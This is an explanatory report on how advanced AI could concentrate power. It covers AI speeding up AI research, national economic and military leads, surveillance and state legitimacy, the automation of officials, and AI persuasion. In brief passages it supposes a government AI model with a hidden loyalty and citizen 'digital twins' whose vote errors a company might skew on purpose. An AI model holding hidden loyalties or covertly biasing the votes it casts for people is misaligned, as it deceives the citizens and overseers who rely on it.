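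None of these numbers directly measures how much faster AI makes AI progress. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered research across the company significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

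### An independent test of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give the system a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing hypotheses and noticing that an approach has failed. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further computing for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

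The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, which are clear rejections. They proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

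Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Newer models might also do better. But the result fits the companies' own reports, in which AI is strongest at carrying out a plan and weakest at deciding what to do.

How much this weakness would hold back the research loop depends on what most AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up progress a lot while people still made the important choices. METR likewise criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Experts disagree about the whole idea. At a July 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI*,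 a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, some participants saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate when the loop would sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their figures imply that doubling research effort about doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop would therefore sustain itself if a gain of about 4.5 points were enough to double research effort. They express this threshold as about 15% more research productivity for each point.

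Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive between the two releases, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. They would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

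The estimate behind that conclusion could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if staff only became twice as productive, the gain was about 4% a point. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold.

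The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. Using tenfold growth in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

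Their estimate leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the next models better. This loop could widen a company's lead even if the research loop never sustained itself, as long as the company kept its customers.

### From a research lead to an economic or military one

A lead in AI research would give one country power over others mainly by speeding up its progress in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once the AI total rivals the human one, overall research effort would start growing at roughly the AI rate. According to the paper, this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than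 ten years.

At that pace, a country with a two-year lead would be about 20 years ahead by today's standards. In a war, that would be like sending the aircraft of 1945 against those of 1925. The paper predicts that mathematics and computing would advance fastest, and that fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would advance less. New weapons also need testing and factories, so a country could know how to build a weapon long before it had enough of them to win a war.

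The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the whole world. The obvious way to get one is military, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, by Tom Davidson, considers whether a country could get one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But Davidson thinks growth might keep speeding up for a while after AI can do everything people can, in which case whoever started first would pull further ahead.

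If a country with 26% of world output, roughly the American share, grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 10%, its output relative to everyone else's would rise by about 18% a year. It would pass half of world output after a little over six years, 90% after about 19 years and 99% after about 34.

This example assumes that the others stay slow for decades, which is the hardest condition to meet. If they instead follow the same path one year later, the leader's share depends on how much its economy grows in a single year. To pass half of world output, it would have to grow almost threefold in that year, and to pass 99%, about 280-fold. A one-year lead would therefore produce domination only at extraordinary growth rates, unless the leader could stop other countries from copying it.

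Davidson concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. In ordinary trade, a leader would sell AI services and robots abroad, and its customers' economies would grow faster too. It would have to give up much of that income to keep its technology to itself.

A large share of output also doesn't guarantee control. Countries with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer country, and the leading country may contain several rival AI companies, a government and courts that check one another. An international lead would become extreme power concentration only if a small group also controlled the leading country.

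### Would rivals wait to be overtaken?

Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think they would, and argue that a state seeking a monopoly on advanced AI must expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished. Rivals could use hackers, insiders or physical sabotage while the data centres were still under construction. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They expect it to produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without lengthy treaty negotiations.

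The threat works only if rivals can see what is happening and do something about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says rivals can probably do both now, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Security at AI projects would also have to stay within a narrow range for years, good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work.

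The research loop, in which AI helps build better AI, shortens the time rivals have to act. If better methods were enough to drive progress, a company could go through several rounds of improvement on chips it already had, without building a new data centre that rivals could see. By the time rivals were sure that a country was pulling away, it might have cyber defences they couldn't break. A rival that worried about this might attack early and on weak evidence, which could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

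### How quickly do others catch up?

So far, AI companies have struggled to keep a lead for long. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on a widely used index with 53 points each, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

Open-weight models are further behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its model scored about 46 on the same index, just ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models. That score is about seven points below the leaders of early September and about 12 below Opus 5.5, so the size of the gap depends a lot on who has just released a model. Still, three companies published models of this quality within a couple of points of one another,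 which is good evidence that the ability to build strong models is spreading.

Falling costs also help companies that trail the leader. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, better methods cut the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company that couldn't afford to match the leader last year may now be able to match what the leader had then. Prices for any given level of capability fall too, though the leader can still charge extra for more capable models.

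Public rankings could miss the lead that matters most here. They compare released models, but a company can use a new model for its own research first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If models began to improve very quickly, a company might keep its best one to itself for longer, and outsiders would see only an older version.

Automation could also slow the spread of ideas. Much knowledge now moves between companies when people change jobs, publish papers or talk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AI did the research, because no humans would hold the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter also expects a company deep into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. But an AI system is a set of files, so a thief who did get in could copy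 all the AI researchers at once, while an employee who leaks can reveal only what he knows.

### Why access to a model may not be enough

Even if every country could download the best model, most could run only a few copies of it. Mint reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At $7,000 a day, one researcher would use $1.75 million worth of AI over 250 working days. A university with the same model but an ordinary budget would still fall behind.

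A handful of large technology companies control most of the world's compute, which is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to use it. The feedback loop could make owning compute more valuable. Today a company with plenty of chips but few good researchers is at a disadvantage. If AI did the research, the company with the most chips could run the most AI researchers.

This is a reason to doubt that a small country or an obscure company could suddenly dominate the world by finding a clever method. Unless the method was extraordinarily good, rivals with far more compute could copy it and run it at a larger scale. The companies and countries already ahead in hardware are therefore the most likely to pull away. Chip makers and cloud companies could still cut off their access to compute, and governments know where most of the hardware is.

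### Possible brakes

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties keep access to the best AI. But wide access also gives dangerous capabilities to more people. A developer could instead offer its best hacking model to several governments and independent defenders, which would limit its monopoly without publishing the model.

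Slowing the leader down is another possibility, and local opposition already does some of this. Cunningham and colleagues report that it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Limits on particular models do less than they seem to. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and the compute it gave them for one type of training fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the compute taken from them went straight to other models. A rule meant to slow AI research would therefore have to cover how companies use their compute, whichever model they are training. A country that adopted such a rule alone would mostly help its rivals.

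Governments also need to know whether a company is pulling away. OpenAI says the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Cunningham and colleagues ask for more specific figures, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company and what share of research spending goes on AI agents. They found no public data on the share spent on agents.

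## Could AI weaken the consent and the officials on which elected government rests?

Governments need officials to apply their rules and citizens who mostly follow them. No democracy has enough police to force everyone to pay taxes or obey the courts, so democracies rely on legitimacy, the belief that they have a right to be obeyed. AI could reduce this reliance by making it easy to force people to obey, or it could move important decisions to unelected companies.

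### Where legitimacy comes from, and why it limits power

Political scientists, drawing on Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, often distinguish three sources of legitimacy. People may accept a government because they could vote it out, because it follows fair procedures, or because it delivers good results such as safety and prosperity. Voters whose party loses usually accept the winner if they think the count was honest. People refused a permit may accept the decision if an official heard their case properly. A dictator can offer results but no real election, so a recession may damage his legitimacy more than a democratic government's.

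Governments need less enforcement when people consider them legitimate. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents and found that their obedience depended more on whether they thought the authorities were legitimate and fair than on fear of punishment. Suppose a country has 40 million taxpayers and 20,000 inspectors, each of whom can investigate 20 people a year. The inspectors can check 1% of taxpayers, which is enough if nearly everyone pays willingly. If a fifth of taxpayers refused, the inspectors would need 20 years to investigate them all. A government that lost its citizens' consent would soon run short of money, unless AI agents could handle the cases its inspectors couldn't.

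Officials can also withhold cooperation, often quietly. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. An official who believes an order is illegal might delay it, ask for it in writing or tell a journalist. The same freedom lets officials obstruct lawful policies they dislike, so elected leaders have honest reasons to want to reduce it.

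### An overbearing state or a hollowed-out one

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe two ways AI that matches skilled people at most mental work could destroy free government. They start from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state much stronger than society can ignore its citizens, and a much weaker one can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. Because both the state and society keep trying to gain power, free societies have to keep adjusting, and a new technology can upset the balance.

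Bullock and colleagues call the overbearing state a "despotic Leviathan" and the hollowed-out state an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 name for the state. Governments could become overbearing if AI let them watch everyone and run their ministries without independent-minded staff. They could become hollow if powerful AI spread faster among companies, individuals and criminals than among public bodies. Private groups might then organise people better than the state could, hide their activities, or interfere in elections.

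The same government could be overbearing towards ordinary people and weak towards its suppliers if it watched its citizens closely through systems rented from companies it couldn't control.

### What automated administration would change

The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how easily a state can see what its citizens are doing. Births, incomes and property became legible when governments started to register them. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make much more of life legible, because software could follow every camera feed continuously, while police today mostly look at recordings after someone reports a crime. But citizens could also use AI to set up complicated finances or false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users would produce a great deal of activity for the state to sort through. Electronic payments have already helped to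 shrink the black market in countries like India, but cryptocurrencies have also given people new ways to launder money.

Cheaper monitoring could also make existing laws harsher in practice, because many are tolerable only when they aren't fully enforced. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions and are seldom fined. In 2022 Tesla recalled a version of its driving software that had learned to do the same. Bullock and colleagues worry that outdated laws would become oppressive if AI applied every rule to everyone. They also think legislators might repeal bad laws once everyone felt their full effect. That depends on legislators being answerable to the people affected. An unaccountable ruler could keep the laws and choose whom to excuse.

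So far governments have mostly used AI to help officials. A US inventory that began in 2023 lists more than 1,000 uses across the federal government, such as translating documents, forecasting crop yields and looking for fraud. Bullock and colleagues found no agents in it that carried out varied and complex work by themselves. Public administration researchers have recommended automating only simple, repetitive decisions. Human-level AI would undermine this advice, because it could do the complicated work better and more cheaply than officials, and a government that cared about good service would have strong reasons to use it.

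Better software could also be fairer. The US tax authority uses a simple automated system to choose which claims for a low-income tax credit to audit, partly because those returns are easy for a machine to check. As a result, it audits Black single mothers especially often. More capable AI could take account of people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

But replacing officials with AI would also remove many people who might object. If the AI can be controlled, Bullock and colleagues expect very few people to control it unless someone deliberately designs ways for many to have a say. They add that nobody can punish an AI system as they could an official, and that agencies relying on the same model could all make the same harmful decision at once. In a large ministry, some officials would probably refuse an illegal order or report it, but copies of one AI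 system would all respond alike.

### Does surveillance actually prevent protest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of the question, predates today's general-purpose AI and examines facial recognition in China. It combines data on over 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, from a database of news reports, with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area.

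It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Officials buy cameras where people protest, so a simple comparison would make cameras look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but which officials can't influence. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that normally encouraged unrest led to less of it than elsewhere.

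The contracts also helped the industry. In the two years after winning one, companies released about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, because unrest leads to contracts, contracts lead to better software, and the software makes further unrest less likely.

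The study is good evidence that this happened in China in the 2010s. It is weaker evidence on whether surveillance could stop a national movement, because a protest that depends on the weather is probably fairly small. News reports may also miss unrest where officials control information best, which would make the cameras look more effective than they were. And China already had a large police force willing to act on the footage.

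Finding opponents is also difficult when they are rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2026, describes a calibration dilemma in setting the threshold at which a system that predicts who is dangerous raises an alarm. With a low threshold, the police harass many harmless people, which creates new enemies, but with a high one they miss real threats. For example, suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 who are plotting against the ruler.

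| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plotters the system flags | 90% | 50% |
| Share of harmless people it flags | 1% | 0.01% |
| Plotters flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Plotters missed | 100 | 500 |

With the low threshold, more than 99% of the people flagged are harmless. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes Chinese policy as alternating between tightening and sudden loosening as officials discover the drawbacks of each.

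More accurate AI would reduce both kinds of error, so the dilemma describes the past better than it predicts the future. A ruler can also watch a suspect more closely instead of arresting them, which creates fewer enemies when the suspicion is wrong and would cost very little if AI did the watching. But plotters are hard to predict from data, because there are few past examples and people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

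Even a correct alarm achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that autocrats still rely on enforcers, who can shirk or change sides, just as soldiers can. Ordinary administration also depends on officials to follow up. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial of software that looked for fake firms in tax records. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process.

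### The same practices in democracies

Elected governments buy many of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, following each from the original idea to its current use.

| Country | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety cameras | Read vehicle number plates |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Compare passers-by with police watchlists |
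| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Flags welfare applications for investigation |
| Israel | Lavender | Marks people as suspected militants for the army |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Combines data on people in Xinjiang and flags suspects |
| Russia | Sfera | Recognises faces on the Moscow metro |

Researchers found that the same features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. Governments gave the police data that other agencies had collected for other purposes. The law did little to deter misuse. Staff didn't follow the rules on human review, so the review had no effect. Some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups.

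Sania and colleagues also found that spreading control among many organisations doesn't guarantee safety. Systems that an army or security service runs centrally are often outside the reach of formal oversight. When many local police forces, companies and agencies share a system, each can say that someone else is responsible.

The study can't show how often such features lead to repression, because Sania and colleagues chose surveillance and policing systems with enough public documentation in English and had no comparison group of systems that caused no harm. The six systems also differ greatly in what they do to people, since a mistake by one may lead to a welfare investigation and a mistake by another to an air strike. The finding that human review often fails is the most worrying for democracies, because many plans for using AI in government depend on human review.

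*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, uses a measure of digital repression that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. Between 2021 and 2025, the average country's score rose from 0.12 to 0.16, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. China, Russia and Myanmar became more repressive, but scores also rose in countries that had long scored low, including the United States, Italy and Argentina.

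Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big reason for the increase. In 2021 only a few repressive states used it much, with China far ahead. Since then it has become cheap enough for poorer governments, whose security forces can now search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could. But we can't tell from the scores alone how much AI contributed, because a government can shut down the internet or block a newspaper without AI. Official claims about AI also need some caution. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the head of Russia's Investigative Committee announced that biometric software had helped identify hundreds of suspects, a claim he would want opponents to believe.

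Feldstein and Joshi also think the same technologies help citizens. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and opened channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media forced their leaders from office. These cases show that digital repression often fails. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the protesters' main tools were phones and social media. Carrozza and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, also reject the assumption that AI helps autocracies more than open societies.

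Activists can probably keep up with governments in some uses of AI, but not in surveillance. An activist with a good AI model can search leaked documents for corruption nearly as well as a ministry can. No activist has access to everyone's bank records and location data, though, and better models make those records more useful to a government that has them.

### Could a ruler automate his subordinates?

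Rulers fear their own officials as well as the public. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) sets out an argument about this fear that the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Dictators need police, censors and administrators, but the ablest of these are also the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is well placed to launch a coup. Dictators have therefore usually preferred loyal mediocrities, which has led to bad decisions and poor handling of crises.

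Suppose an able official's work is worth 10 a year to the ruler, a mediocre one's is worth 4, and a betrayal loses him 100.

| | Value of work | Chance of betrayal in a year | Value after expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able official | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Loyal but mediocre official | 4 | 2% | 2 |
| Able official watched by AI | 10 | 5% | 5 |

Without AI, the ruler does better with the mediocre official, but if AI monitoring halves the chance that the able official betrays him, he does better with the able one. Monitoring would also halve the mediocre official's risk of betrayal, but that would raise his value to the ruler only to 3.

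Gunitsky and Schneier think AI offers autocrats both this kind of monitoring and a chance to replace officials altogether. China's Zero Trust system compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. A system like this can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Replacement has begun in small ways. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that such presenters need no salary and can't be arrested. They also won't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as the Russian television employee Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run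 half of its federal government's operations within two years.

The evidence for monitoring officials is better than the evidence for replacing them, which consists mostly of announcements. But in 2019 local governments began to roll back the monitoring system Zero Trust under pressure from the officials it was watching. An autocrat may struggle to impose such a system on the people who have to install it.

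Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that automation would give the ruler new people to fear. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne. Engineers could decide which threats reach the ruler, delay an alert by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail while a rival marched on the capital. Russia already makes concessions to keep its technical staff. When many of them fled after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered tax exemptions for their firms, cheap mortgages and deferment from conscription. It can't tell in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all happy.

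Automation would also make betrayal less frequent but more damaging for a ruler. If he had 50 closely watched officials who acted separately, each with a 5% chance of betraying him in a given year, he would lose two or three a year on average and almost never ten at once. If one team of engineers ran the AI that did all 50 jobs, and the team had the same 5% chance of turning on him, he would lose nobody in most years, but about once in 20 years he would lose control of all 50 jobs.

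Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' plans, under American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local allies. The Byzantine emperors hired them, and Bahrain's police are mostly Pakistani. A ruler who rents foreign AI may worry less about his own court, but he will depend on a foreign government that can cut him off.

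The argument depends on AI continuing to need skilled people to run it. Gunitsky expects this for the foreseeable future, but says that one prominent AI researcher disagreed with him. OpenAI's figures from 2026 support him for now, since people still had to step in on over half of its longer successful tasks. If AI could maintain itself, domestic engineers would lose their leverage over the ruler. The ruler would then depend on whoever had trained the system, and on being able to tell whether it was loyal to him.

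Elected leaders usually cannot legally dismiss civil servants for disloyalty. But Nagawa argues that AI lets illiberal leaders find and punish, on a large scale, officials they consider disloyal, by merging and searching records once held in separate systems. Such a leader wouldn't need to replace the civil service, because few officials would risk contacting a journalist if they expected someone to read their messages.

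### When companies make the rules

A state could be hollowed out without any crime or rebellion if private companies decided matters that used to belong to parliaments. AI companies already decide what their models will refuse to do, who may use them and which risks are acceptable. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed limits on governments. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate when a democracy uses them on its own population, but accepts their use against hostile autocracies. He wants new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, because AI could create situations that existing laws were not written for.

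Many people would agree with these limits, but company rules lack two of the three sources of legitimacy. Citizens can't vote a chief executive out, and a company can rewrite its terms without a public hearing or an independent judge. The only source left is good results, as judged by the company and its customers. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this objection, because a law would have the authority of an elected parliament. Until such a law exists, a contract term or a model's training may be the only limit on some government uses of AI, as it was in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.

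The main federal response to company power in September 2026 left the companies to check themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it.

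Outside auditors could still matter, because their findings can embarrass a company and insurers, investors and customers may care about them. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do for their financial accounts, the auditors will have some reason to avoid offending them. Because the accord isn't legislation, Congress had no vote on it and citizens can't use it to sue. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). An overseer without legal powers would depend on the president being willing to pressure the companies, and the president could also use that pressure for his own purposes.

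The American executive could still act against a single AI company within weeks. The Commerce Department's order in June made Anthropic withdraw its best models, and the Department of War excluded the company from its supply chain. But the general rules for the industry remained voluntary. The executive therefore looks strong but has few laws to guide it. An AI company facing such an executive has good reason to please the president, who might then gain influence over its AI without any change in the law.

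Governments could also lose authority by failing to keep up with requests from citizens who use AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Estonia's former government technology chief Luukas Ilves described "agentic flooding", in which citizens use AI to send public bodies unprecedented numbers of applications and requests. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then, with AI's help, five in two weeks. Ilves fears that governments will respond by requiring visits in person or declarations that no AI was involved. Such rules would reduce the number of requests by turning away people with legitimate needs, who might then look to private services instead.

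### How AI could strengthen consent

Ilves is optimistic about governments that redesign their services, and thinks almost any public service, even a building permit, could take about a minute from start to finish by 2031. In New York, restaurants wait about a year and a half for permission to put tables on the pavement, and Schneider says most of the steps involve filling in or correcting forms. Ilves expects faster services to make people more satisfied with their government and so support its legitimacy. He also points out that in much of the rich world the average doctor, teacher or office worker in public service is over 50, so governments may need automation just to maintain services as staff retire.

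Good services add to only one source of legitimacy, though. An autocrat could also issue permits in a minute, and might use the resulting popularity to postpone elections that few people would miss. Ilves hopes that a newly elected leader could rebuild a public service in a day, but a leader with worse intentions could do it just as quickly, before a court or a newspaper had time to object.

Other proposals would strengthen elections and procedures directly. Schneier calls democracy an information system that turns what people want into policy. In *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), he says AI can help legislators write laws with less dependence on lobbyists and help local candidates run for office. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with several more ideas. In one chapter, Sharoff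 suggests using AI to explain official language to people who find it hard, and to help them turn their experience into arguments that a public debate will take seriously. Another chapter describes the Swiss city of Aarau, which adopted a fairer voting method and found that more proposals won and more voters got something they had supported.

The most ambitious proposal is a "digital twin", an AI model of each citizen that votes for them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if a twin matched its owner's interests in 99% of cases, people might reasonably let it represent them when they lacked time or knowledge. But errors in the other 1% could decide a close vote. If 51% of citizens support a proposal and 49% oppose it, random errors would change about as many votes in each direction and barely affect the result. If every error favoured the opponents, a 1% error rate would tie the vote and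 a 2% rate would reverse it. Errors in one direction are quite likely if all the twins run on one company's model, and that company might introduce them on purpose.

Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people would lose something by handing their part in a shared decision to machines. Losing voters accept a result partly because they took part in the vote. They might not accept the result of a vote between machines, even an accurate one.

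### Possible brakes

Some of the most useful protections need no new technology. Sania and colleagues found governments reusing administrative data for policing and political punishment. A law that kept tax, health and police records apart would make it harder to build a detailed picture of each citizen or official, but it would also slow honest services and make fraud harder to find. Bullock and colleagues suggest privacy-enhancing technologies to reduce these drawbacks. For example, a system could confirm that someone qualified for a benefit without showing the person's income to the office that paid it. Nagawa wants lawmakers to extend civil servants' legal protections to the data states now collect on their own staff.

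Audits could check whether government AI follows the law when a leader's instructions conflict with it. They would also have to examine how people use the AI. A reviewer who handles 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. An auditor could insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewer rejects.

An audit of government AI can't be fully independent if the officials being audited can fire the auditor. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how the US government used AI during the cost-cutting campaign of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Officials avoided or ignored transparency and privacy rules, and the administration fired the inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal agencies. For months it wasn't clear who was accountable for DOGE's actions.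 Auditors who report to a parliament or a court would be harder for a president to remove than those inside the executive.

The bodies that check the executive would also need AI of similar quality. If a ministry could draft a thousand regulations a week and a parliamentary committee still read them by hand, the committee could review few of them, whatever its formal powers. Forethought recommends empowering several actors so that no small group is the only one with advanced AI. Legislatures, courts and opposition parties could get access to the same models as the government, with enough computing to use them. But, as with the armed services, using a different supplier would protect them if the government's model had a hidden loyalty. Schneier suggests a public option, meaning AI that a public body develops and runs. This would give courts and legislatures an alternative to private suppliers.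 It would also need protection from the executive, or the president might control both the government's AI and the systems meant to check it.

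## Could control of AI systems become control over what people know and believe?

Courts, legislatures and voters can check a government only if they can find out what it is doing. Most people learn about public affairs from journalists, researchers, officials and one another, and nobody controls all of these sources. If people ask AI systems instead, the companies that run those systems, and anyone who can pressure them, could gain influence over what the public believes. They would not need a lead in scientific discovery to do so, because this influence depends on who answers people's questions.

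Influence of this kind could grow in three ways. A campaign or government could use AI to persuade people to adopt a position. A company could slant the everyday answers its system gives without arguing for anything. AI could also take income away from the people who find things out, leaving fewer independent sources to contradict a false or one-sided answer. Researchers have studied the first much more thoroughly than the other two.

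### AI against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

In early 2025 chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos political campaigns used. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found no consistent difference between the two in experiments with 10,417 people. By August newer models were more persuasive than the videos. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with people who had watched an unrelated video, support was about 20 percentage points higher among those who had talked to a chatbot arguing for the policy, and 13.5 points higher among those who had watched a campaign video. All four models tested were more persuasive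 than the campaign video. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest.

A 30-second advertisement is a fairly weak opponent because it can't answer questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They chatted with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

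| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
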